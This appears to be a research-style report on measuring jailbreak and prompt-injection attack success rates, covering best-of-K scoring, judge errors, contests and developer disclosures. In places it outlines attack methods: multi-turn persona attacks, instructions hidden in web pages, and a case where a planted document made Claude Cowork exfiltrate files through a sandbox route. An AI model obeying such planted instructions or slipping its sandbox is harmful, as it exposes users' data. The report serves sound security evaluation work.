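Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading, because most ASRs count attack goals instead of attacks. For example, a tester may try hundreds of prompts to get instructions for creating a phishing website. If a single prompt works, the goal counts as met and the failed prompts are left out of the rate.

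### Four choices behind every rate

An attack success rate (ASR) estimates the probability that an attack succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues show that this probability has no definite value until the testers have made four choices. For example, a bank that wants to know how often strangers could get its chatbot to help with fraud can't get a definite answer until its testers have made those choices.

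- The success criterion states what counts as misbehaviour. The bank might count any reply that isn't a refusal, or only replies that would help a real fraudster.
- The distribution of attack goals states which requests the figure covers and in what proportions. Requests that fraudsters actually send would give a different rate from a list that researchers wrote in an afternoon.
- The conditions include what the attackers know, what tools they have and how the bank has set up the chatbot.
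- The rule of aggregation states how several attempts at one goal become a single result.

Two red teams could test the same chatbot in the same week, make these choices differently, and correctly report 5% and 80%.

Chouldechova and colleagues propose two tests for a fair comparison of ASRs. The comparison has conceptual coherence if it would still be meaningful if both true success probabilities were known exactly. It has measurement validity if the reported rates estimate those probabilities accurately. A comparison can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a red team could define misbehaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it without error, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

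A comparison between two systems can be unfair even if both take identical tests. If a developer has trained its new model on the test prompts, the model will do better on them without being any safer against other prompts. Identical tests also aren't always necessary. A study of toxic speech in Canada would need one definition of toxicity but different prompts in English and French.

Attack success rates (ASRs) often can't be meaningfully compared between types of risk. If a model has an ASR of 80% for adult content and 30% for crime, it may be worse at refusing adult content, or the researchers may have written milder requests in that category. Nobody has a good way to make the two sets of requests equally difficult. The comparison would make sense if both sets were random samples of what users ask, because the rates would then measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

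### How repeated attempts raise the rate

Under best-of-K scoring, a goal counts as met if any of K attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a probability p of success, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1%, the chance is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392.

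The last of these numbers comes from a real study. Huang and colleagues tested an attack called Generation Exploitation on Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 and reported an ASR of 0.89. An older attack called GCG scored 0.31, and they concluded that theirs was more effective. But for their own attack, they sampled 392 responses to each request (eight under each of 49 settings), used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and judged that one. For GCG, they generated and judged a single response. An attack that worked 0.56% of the time on every request would reach an ASR of 0.89 with 392 attempts per request if a judge checked them all.

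Chouldechova and colleagues reran much of the experiment. With one attempt per request, the new method's success rate stayed at about 20% under most settings. That is lower than GCG's 31%, although the two figures come from separate experiments. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts, as the new method had.

The rerun also showed that two settings can have nearly the same one-attempt rate and very different best-of-K rates. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, hardly changed the average success rate until the highest temperatures. But some requests that had often worked now worked less often, while others went from almost no chance of working to a small one. Repeated attempts turn small chances into likely successes, so the best-of-49 rate rose.

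Suppose a tenth of goals always succeed against one model and the rest never do, while every goal has a 10% chance of success on each attempt against another. Both models have an ASR of 10% with one attempt. With ten attempts, the rate is still 10% for the first model but about 65% for the second.

An elaborate attack can also look better than it is when it gets more attempts than the baseline. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, giving each method about 50 attempts per request. Their baseline was the same requests without a jailbreak, sent only once. On the smallest chat version of Llama 2, one of the safest models in their study, the baseline success rate was 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, the rate rose to 0.83. The best jailbreak had scored 0.88, and most of the others had scored below 0.6.

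The two teams used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable. Llama 2 is also an old model, so its rates are weak evidence about current ones. But a new attack scored by best-of-K still needs to beat plain requests with the same number of attempts, and a study without this baseline can't show that the attack adds anything.

### What the Claude Opus 4.5 results show

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and has since replaced it, but its published results are a useful example because they show how the attack success rate changes with the number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested the model on its Agent Red Teaming benchmark. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) gives the success rates from Anthropic's chart as 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100.

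If every target were equally hard and every attempt independent, a 4.7% rate would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate rose much more slowly, so some targets must have been much harder than others, or attempts on the same target must have tended to fail together. The table compares the results with three simple models:

| Attempts | Measured | All targets equally hard | 63% of targets fall 7.5% of the time, 37% never | 59% of targets fall 7.9% of the time, 41% fall 0.1% |
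|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 33.5% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| 1,000 | not reported | 100% | 63.0% | 85% |

Both mixed models fit the measurements almost perfectly, but they predict different results after 1,000 attempts. In one, 37% of targets are completely safe, while in the other, an attacker who kept trying would eventually break most of those targets. The published rates for one, ten and 100 attempts aren't enough to tell which model is right, so it would be a mistake to extend the curve beyond the range that Gray Swan tested.

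The curve is also based on an unusual set of attacks. Anthropic explains in the Opus 4.5 system card, its report on the model's tests at release, that Gray Swan collected attacks from a contest with thousands of expert participants and kept a subset that worked well on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* rightly calls the attacks "very strong". An average attacker would probably have a success rate below 4.7%, but a skilled one who studied this model might do better, because the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance.

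VentureBeat mislabeled these numbers as coding results from an automated attacker called Shade. For that test, Anthropic's system card reports success rates of 0.3% with one attempt and 10.0% with 200 when the model used extended thinking. VentureBeat's table also put the 4.7% beside an 89% that other testers had measured on another company's model with different attacks, although the article warned that such figures are hard to compare.

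The relevant value of K depends on the attacker. Someone who hides an instruction on a popular web page gets roughly one attempt at each agent that reads it. Someone who wants a particular company's files can keep trying until the company notices. If the company blocks people after about ten failed attacks, the ten-attempt rate is the most relevant, because the company would stop the attacker well before 100 attempts.

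Even the one-attempt rate needs careful interpretation when the attack is an instruction hidden in a web page. An average of 4.7% could mean that every instruction works on about one agent in 20, or that one instruction in 20 works on nearly every agent and the rest never work. The expected number of victims is the same, but in the second case a single page could compromise almost everyone who uses the agent to read it.

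Newer Claude models do much better on such tests. In July 2026, Anthropic said it had retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. On the replacement benchmark, attackers had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts. The replacement uses new scenarios and attacks, so the fall from 4.7% to 0.2% doesn't measure how much the models improved.

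Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, and reported success rates both per attempt and per scenario. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). If the scenarios had been equally hard, a rate of 0.56% would have produced successes in about 27 of them. Knowing that the successes were concentrated in fewer scenarios helps a developer decide where to look for the cause.

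### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

The calculations so far have assumed that the judge is always right, but judges make two kinds of mistake. These are described by the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

Let a be the true success rate. Real successes make up a share a of all attacks, and the judge recognises TPR × a. Failures make up the other 1 − a, and the judge wrongly adds FPR × (1 − a). The reported rate will therefore be, on average:

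expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

This explains the earlier example from Chouldechova and colleagues, in which a judge with 80% accuracy gives two equally vulnerable systems different scores. The judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
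| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

System A's result is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46, and system B's is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. Larger samples would only make this false difference of 0.14 look more certain.

If testers know the judge's error rates on each system, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system B. To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to label a sample of responses from each system. Applying error rates measured on one system to the other would reintroduce the problem.

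Judges behave differently on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, gave safe answers in a distinctive style, and two judges often mistook them for harmful ones. In another comparison of old models, a rule-based judge gave an attack a 24% success rate on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, giving the same attack 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

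### False successes when real ones are rare

As models become harder to attack, false positives matter more. Suppose 1% of 10,000 attacks really succeed, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It counts 90 of the 100 real successes, along with 495 of the 9,900 failures. The reported attack success rate is 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate, and 85% of the recorded successes are false. Mistaken yes answers can outnumber real breaches in a survey for the same reason.

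The formula can correct the ASR, but at such low rates the result is sensitive to small errors in the estimated FPR. If the testers estimate the FPR as 5.5% instead of 5%, the corrected rate falls from 1% to about 0.4%, and if they estimate it as 4.5%, the rate rises to about 1.6%. Testers would have to check about 7,300 failed attacks to estimate an FPR of 5% to within half a percentage point.

It would take people much less work to check all 585 recorded successes and throw out the false ones. They could then check a random sample of the recorded failures to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

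*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, November 2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The lead author also labelled every response by hand. OpenAI's moderation tool counted 40 of the 520 Llama 3 responses as successful attacks (7.7%), but the lead author did not count 34 of those 40 (85%) as successes. Nearly all of the 34 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool checked only the response, so the word "bomb" could be enough to trigger it.

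The choice of judge also determined which model looked weaker:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |

The HarmBench classifier, a program built to judge red-team results, missed 16 of the 26 successes that the human labeler found for Llama 3. Fourteen of these were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. A researcher could have concluded that Llama 3 was the safer model by using only this classifier, or the less safe one by using only the moderation tool, but the human labels show no clear difference between the two models.

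Some comparisons were much more robust. Wan and colleagues also tried a second method of attack, and all eight judges scored it as far more effective. The gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the judge, too large for any plausible judge error to reverse. A difference of two or three points between models deserves much less trust.

### Disagreements about what counts as success

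Judges can also disagree without either being mistaken, because they apply different success criteria. Wan and colleagues collected a response in which Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody. The response counts as a successful attack if the test is meant to measure whether the model refuses such requests, but not if it is meant to measure whether the model could mislead the public.

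Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Many of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever the judge measured.

The cutoff for counting a response as a success also affects the ASR. One judge in the study rated responses from 1 to 5. For the same responses and scores, the ASR was 4.6% when the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as successes and 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5.

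One person assigned the human labels using a clearly stated criterion but couldn't check every factual claim, so the labels are an imperfect standard. Someone with a different criterion, or more knowledge of the subject, would have assigned some labels differently.

### Judges inside automated scanners

Companies that test their own systems often use a vulnerability scanner, a program that sends many attacks and calculates an ASR for each type. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examined how much these rates depend on the judge. The study used garak, the scanner whose probes appeared as "incidents" in the public dataset described earlier.

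The Fujitsu researchers ran 25 categories of attack against Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini. They used up to 100 prompts per category and repeated each scan three times, which produced about 23,000 responses. Two judges assessed every response. One was garak's own, which mostly looks for fixed words or patterns. The other was a language model, Grok 4.1, with general instructions for recognising a successful attack.

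The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and in six they disagreed on more than half. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in Misleading. At 97%, the judges can't have been measuring the same thing. A company could move from near the top of that scale to near the bottom by changing a setting in its scanner.

To find out which judge was better, Erez and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.2, assess the responses in the 22 unstable categories. Garak's judge matched GPT-5.2's assessments 72% of the time, and Grok matched them 89% of the time. Garak's simple rules still did better in four categories, so replacing every rule with a language model would make some results worse.

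These percentages measure agreement with GPT-5.2, which also makes mistakes. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with it on 93%. That is reassuring overall, but the sample averages only eight responses for each of the 25 categories. Seven of GPT-5.2's 14 errors were failed attacks that it counted as successes in just two categories, so its verdicts there may be much less reliable. The two language models may also make some of the same mistakes, which would make Grok look better than it is.

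Erez and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge can move a reported ASR by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This is closer to a worst case than to a typical error, because they base the range on how often Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, and disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. If Grok counts ten failed attacks as successes and ten successful attacks as failures, it makes 20 errors but its ASR is still correct.

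The tested remedy, using Grok for every category, added about $5 to a scan that cost roughly $15. A company can therefore afford to run two judges on the same responses and have people review the categories where the judges disagree.

### Test requests that broke no policy

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate can mislead if the testers chose the wrong requests. In the comparison of 17 jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten for each of 16 activities that AI companies restrict. Without any jailbreak, the models complied with 31% to 52% of them, and up to 94% in some categories.

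Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. One in the adult content category was "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Answering this doesn't violate the companies' policies under any reasonable reading, but the study counted the answer as a successful attack.

The problem was just as serious in the category for political activities, where Chu and colleagues reported a success rate of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited political campaigning, including producing material aimed at particular groups. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests, one would clearly break the policy if the model complied, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Several only asked whether the model could do something. Llama 3 refused the one request that was clearly prohibited.

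An attack success rate is misleading if it counts a model's answers to permitted requests as failures. The formula for judge error can't correct this if the judge accurately recorded that the model complied. Before anyone runs the test, someone who knows the policy should read each request and decide whether answering it would break the policy. They should remove requests that are clearly allowed and report borderline ones separately, since a single rate would mix real failures with disputes about the rules.

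### Contests that count attempts

Public contests attract far more attackers than a company could hire. In March 2025, the security company Pangea offered $10,000 in prizes to people who could get past the defences of AI systems in three virtual rooms. *Pangea Unveils Definitive Study on GenAI Vulnerabilities* (Gamble, 2025) reports that more than 800 people from 85 countries made nearly 330,000 attempts.

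About one in ten attempts succeeded against basic protections, which were instructions in the system prompt. That rate applies only to attempts against those protections, not to all 330,000 attempts. Gamble writes that layered defences reduced successful attacks "by orders of magnitude", and only one contestant, a professional penetration tester, escaped all three rooms.

The one-in-ten figure is a share of attempts, so it can't mean that one AI system in ten is vulnerable. The contest's targets were three fixed rooms that Pangea built itself, so ten times as many participants would not have added any information about the systems that other companies use.

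The success rate per attempt also depends on which participants keep trying, and for how long. Suppose ten experts each succeed on their second attempt and then stop, while ten beginners each fail 98 times. That makes ten successes in 1,000 attempts, or 1%, even though half of the participants succeeded. If the beginners had stopped after eight attempts each, the rate would have been 10% against the same defences.

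Pangea's contestants were volunteers who averaged about 400 attempts each. They may be more skilled than ordinary users and less skilled than professional criminals. They also faced no risk of arrest or account closure, and those risks would discourage most real attackers from making 400 attempts. Some of these differences raise the success rate and others lower it, and the contest's data can't show which effect is larger.

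The result about layered defences is plausible, but Pangea sells such defences and designed each room to be harder than the last. A better test would have kept the task the same and randomly assigned contestants to rooms with and without the extra layers.

Later contests have had lower success rates. In the one Dziemian and colleagues describe, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. Its organisers used different targets from those in Pangea's contest and often required the agent to hide the harmful action as well as carry it out, so the lower rate doesn't show that AI systems had become three times as safe.

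### Red teaming as proof that a failure exists

Many red teams never intended to measure a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude such work from their criticism because a red team can provide an "existence proof", an example of a system failing in a particular way. It can also uncover types of failure that nobody had thought to look for.

One successful attack is enough to prove that a vulnerability exists, even if the red team's attempts aren't representative of real attacks. Suppose a bank requires that its AI agent never transfer money without a customer's approval. If a red team gets the agent to do so once, and people confirm from the logs that the money moved, the agent doesn't meet the requirement. This is true whether the team needed three attempts or 3,000, and whether or not its members resemble real criminals. The number of attempts would help the bank decide how urgent the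 problem is, but the engineers can start looking for the cause straight away.

Of more than 800 contestants, one escaped Pangea's third room, a professional who spent two days on the attack. That success rate is tiny, but the escape proves that a determined person could beat the room's defences.

Red teams can also give good evidence about whether a fix works, if they keep everything else the same. Anthropic repeated its coding test of Opus 5 with added software that checks incoming material for planted instructions. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack fell from 13 out of 40 to four. The scenarios and the number of attempts per scenario didn't change, so the software probably caused most of the improvement. An attacker who adapted to the defence might still find a way past it.

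Red teaming is much better at proving that a failure exists than that it doesn't. In Anthropic's test of how Opus 4.5 operates a computer, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts when the model used extended thinking. Without it, attackers succeeded in 28.6% of scenarios. The 200-attempt rates in Anthropic's table are all multiples of one fourteenth, so there were probably only 14 scenarios. If they were a random sample of possible scenarios, zero failures in 14 would give a 95% confidence interval of 0% to about 23% for the failure rate. Anthropic responded to the perfect score by planning stronger attacks.

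## Figures that AI developers publish, and outside comparisons of their models

In 2026, a company choosing an AI model would have had trouble comparing the attack success rates that developers published in their system cards, because developers tested different products, allowed different numbers of attempts and counted different things. Outside testers can run the same test on several models, but they usually test the models rather than the products that other companies build on them.

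### What four developers disclosed in spring 2026

In June 2026 VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had disclosed about prompt injection:

| Developer and system | Setting | Safeguards | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | web browser, 10 attempts in each of 129 environments | off, then on | attempts that succeeded | 31.5%, then 0.5% |
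| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | coding, single attempts | off, then on | attempts that succeeded | 7.03%, then 2.09% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | connectors, which link a model to services such as email | not stated | attacks that the model resisted | 96.3% |
| Google, Gemini 3 | none | | | no figure |
| Meta, LlamaFirewall | AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks | off, then on | attacks that succeeded | 17.6%, then 1.75% |

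OpenAI's figure looks the most different because it counts failed attacks. It implies that 3.7% of attacks succeeded. The previous model resisted 99.8% of attacks, so the success rate rose roughly 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%, while the published score fell by only 3.5 percentage points.

Even after that conversion, 3.7% and 31.5% aren't comparable, because OpenAI used attacks it already knew about, while Anthropic's professional red-teamers could change their approach in response to what the model did. Meta's figure describes a set of guard programs that other companies can add to their systems, so it isn't a rate for any Meta model in a finished product.

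Google wrote that Gemini 3 had increased resistance to prompt injection but gave no number. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) discusses a Google DeepMind report which found that testing a defence only with attacks designed for something else can create false confidence. That finding is useful to testers, but it doesn't give buyers a rate for Gemini.

By September OpenAI had retired its connectors test because recent models were scoring close to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives newer results for indirect prompt injection. The model resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's own test. In a test with 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's public contests, attackers had an 8.5% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts.

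The extra attempts explain only part of that gap. If 0.21% of attempts succeed, 15 attempts at each target can break at most 15 × 0.21%, or about 3.2%, of the targets. So Gray Swan must have used stronger attacks or harder scenarios. One likely reason is that OpenAI's in-house test used GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI had trained Astra to resist.

The Gray Swan result also comes closest to allowing a comparison between developers. Anthropic reported 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark of the same kind, and OpenAI reported 27.0% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer would need to know that both developers used the same attacks and similar safeguards before concluding that Opus 5 is about four times as hard to attack as Astra.

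### One model with many true figures

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show that figures for a single model can vary widely. The coding and computer-use results below come from VentureBeat, and the browser results come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of a later Anthropic system card.

| What the agent was using | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
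|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tools | 200 | off | 0% |
| A computer's screen and mouse | 1 | off | 17.8% |
| A computer's screen and mouse | 200 | on | 57.1% |
| A computer's screen and mouse | 200 | off | 78.6% |
| A web browser | not given | on | 7.4% |
| A web browser | not given | off | 80.4% |

Someone could truthfully write that attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeed, or that they succeed four times in five.

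The safeguards clearly helped in the browser, but the evidence that they helped with computer use is weak. As with Opus 4.5, the 200-attempt rates for computer use are multiples of one fourteenth, so 78.6% is probably 11 scenarios out of 14 and 57.1% is probably 8. If so, the safeguards protected three more scenarios, which could easily be chance. The browser rates match 119 and 11 successes in 148 tests, a difference too large to plausibly be chance.

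The 31.5% for Opus 4.8 should be read with similar care. About 406 of 1,290 attempts succeeded, with ten attempts in each of 129 browser environments. Those successes could have come from anywhere between 41 and all 129 environments, so Anthropic also published the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded. With safeguards on, about six attempts succeeded, and none did when Anthropic also turned off extended thinking.

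A developer can also change its rates by changing the test. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not put on general sale, failed one of the 148 browser tests (0.7%) without safeguards. In the newer set of 129 environments, 5.9% of attacks on it succeeded. The newer attacks were presumably harder to resist, but a reader who saw only the two percentages might conclude that the model had become less secure.

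In July Anthropic reported that no attack on Opus 5 had succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder describes this as near-immunity "in its own software", which suggests that the safeguards were on. If so, the comparable figure for Opus 4.8 is 0.5%, not 31.5%. Even if Anthropic had picked the scenarios at random, zero failures in 129 would leave a 95% confidence interval of 0% to about 2.8% for the share of such scenarios that an attacker could break.

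### Incentives to publish, and what outsiders can't do

VentureBeat found that the highest prompt injection rates published that spring were Anthropic's. Anthropic was also the only one of the four developers to publish results for several settings, varying the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. Journalists and competitors can quote the worst of those results, but they have nothing to quote against a developer that publishes no rate. A developer that reported only its safest setting would look more secure than one that reported several settings for an identical model.

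Openness can also benefit a developer. VentureBeat counted the 31.5% in Anthropic's favour and advised buyers to regard any setting without a published rate as untested. A company that markets itself on safety may gain more from such coverage than it loses from an alarming number.

Developers also choose which tests to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped reporting results for direct prompt injection, in which the user types the attack, and argued that indirect attacks matter more to businesses. That is a reasonable view, but dropping the results makes comparisons with earlier years harder, as does OpenAI's retirement of the connectors test.

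A developer's wording also affects how readers understand its results. In June, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as "broadly comparable" to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in resisting attacks, with scores between the two on coding and computer use and a record low on a Gray Swan benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports criticism from researchers who thought this reassuring summary hid a decline. Both can be accurate, because a score between those of two earlier models is better than one and worse than the other. The researchers found similar declines in the documentation for GPT-5.5, which fits the fall in its connectors score.

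Developers' figures need careful reading for these reasons, but outsiders can't easily produce equivalents. A developer can test a model before release, switch off its safeguards, and make unlimited attempts without losing its account. OpenAI tested GPT-Red against its older model GPT-5.1 in an internal copy of the contest environment that Dziemian and colleagues used. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Contests between people may therefore greatly understate what a well-funded attacker with good automated tools could do.

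Developers can reduce doubts about independence by bringing in outside attackers. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, and ran a one-week bug bounty in which red-teamers attacked the model live. Anthropic still decided what to test and publish, though it did disclose that Opus 4.8 had done worse on coding than its predecessor.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

An outside tester can at least give every model the same test. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI for Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made a total of 6,986 attacks across all the models in conversations of several turns, where an attacker could rephrase a refused request, adopt a persona or build up to the request gradually.

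| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally secure against single-prompt attacks, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. A buyer who saw only the single-prompt results would miss this difference.

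The rates for Nova Lite and Amazon's two other models fell by more than half when the attacker had several turns. An attacker with several turns can always begin with the prompt that works best on its own, so extra turns shouldn't make the same goal harder to reach. The two tests must therefore have used different requests or attacks, and some of the increase for the other models may come from that difference rather than from persistence.

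The Grok comparison is stronger evidence, because the model and the test stayed the same and only the reasoning setting changed. If Conley and Chang spread the attacks evenly, each model faced about 466 attacks in 97 conversations. If every attack is independent, the margin of error around the 43.5% is about 4.5 percentage points. If attacks within a conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the margin could be as large as 10 points. The 45-point drop is far outside either margin, but differences of two or three points between the Claude models could easily be due to chance.

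Conley and Chang used success labels that Cisco's testing system had already assigned. They did not recheck the labels or report how often human reviewers agreed with them, so labeling errors could account for some of the differences between models.

The testing company Promptfoo, whose figures VentureBeat cites, also tested GPT-5.2. Its attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time over multiple turns, compared with 4.7% and 23.5% in Cisco's tests. The two testers' results were close for simple attacks but differed by a factor of more than three for multi-turn attacks, where testers make many more choices about how the attacker behaves.

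Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits when buyers worry about the models. But the researchers disclose that they deliberately included prompts that had worked well before and tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would have. They also warn that the rates do not estimate real-world prevalence.

### What it costs to break a model

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, reports a model's security as the number of dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI tested four models in July with several hundred thousand prompts, using an automated toolkit that combined parts of known jailbreaks into new attacks. FAR.AI then calculated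 the dollar figure for an attacker with the same toolkit.

Finding an attack that worked in every field tested cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked for hacking alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no such universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

A simple formula shows what this unit adds to a percentage:

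expected cost = cost of testing one attack / share of attacks that work

Suppose each candidate attack costs 50 cents to test. If one candidate in 100 works, an attacker will spend about $50 on average to find one that does. If one in 30,000 works, the attacker will spend about $15,000. Success rates of 1% and 0.003% would both look close to zero on a chart, but a teenager could afford to spend $50, while $15,000 would put off many people.

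The cost also reflects that a universal jailbreak is reusable. It works on most requests in a field, so the attacker can keep asking, whereas a single success on one request might be luck. But $14,000 is a small sum for a government or a large criminal group, and it is only the cost of finding the attack. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, everyone else can use it for almost nothing.

The cost of finding a jailbreak is also a biased measure of security. FAR.AI's main figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and it found that expertise could increase the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. If usage fees make up nearly all of the cost and the developer halves its prices, jailbreaks also become almost 50% cheaper to find, even though the safeguards haven't changed.

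FAR.AI argues that the weakest available model largely determines how safe the public is, because someone who wants help with a weapon can try several models. That makes the lowest cost on the leaderboard more informative than the average. The argument applies much less to prompt injection, where the attacker has to target whatever model the victim uses.

### Trackers, contests and government institutes

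Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a more current comparison. In December 2026 it had reports on 78 models, including some released the month before. For requests about chemical weapons, it gives a single attempt a 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. However, it also tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so it isn't entirely independent of the companies whose models it compares.

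Other outside testers have an incentive to find high rates. The security company PromptArmor tests how well models resist attacks while doing office work. It advertises its *FrontierBreach* benchmark as having leading attack success rates against models from every provider, and as the only known benchmark with any success against Gemini 4 Carbon. Like other tests built from selected strong attacks, *FrontierBreach* is better for finding weaknesses than for estimating what an ordinary company will face.

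Government institutes have no product to sell, and two of them contributed to the hacking competition described earlier. The paper by Dziemian and colleagues has three authors from CAISI in the US and two from the UK's AI Security Institute. The competition is therefore the closest thing to a government-backed comparison of how models resist prompt injection, although Gray Swan ran it. The paper also has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but none from Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate per attempt. Nothing suggests that this imbalance affected the results, since members of the public made the attacks, but an institute could avoid any doubt by choosing the scenarios and publishing the results itself.

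### From a model's rate to the products built on it

A company that builds on a model may not get the level of security suggested by the developer's headline figure. The 0.5% browser rate for Opus 4.8 applies to Anthropic's own products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork. According to VentureBeat, companies that use the model through Anthropic's API don't get the safeguards in those products. Unless they add their own, the 31.5% rate is more relevant to their browser agents. Samadi warns that readers who see only the result with safeguards may credit the model with protection that comes from the software around it.

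A developer may sell the same model with different protections. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. A test of how often the model helps with hacking could therefore give quite different rates for the two products.

A product's risk also depends on the instructions it gives the model. OpenAI tested its models in simulated offices where tasks were ambiguous and permissions confusing, but every task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. When OpenAI added a policy that told the model when to ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 7.4%. A company that left out such a policy could therefore have a much riskier agent than a competitor that included one, even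 if both used the same model.

Permissions can themselves create a weakness. Days after Claude Cowork launched, PromptArmor showed that an attacker could steal a user's private files by planting a document with hidden instructions in a folder that Cowork could read. Cowork ran in a sandbox meant to restrict where it could send data, but the sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers, and the attack used that route.

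For these reasons, a model's attack success rate doesn't measure the prevalence of a vulnerability among products. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly warns that the 3.77% success rate of indirect attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests isn't the chance of a breach in a live product.

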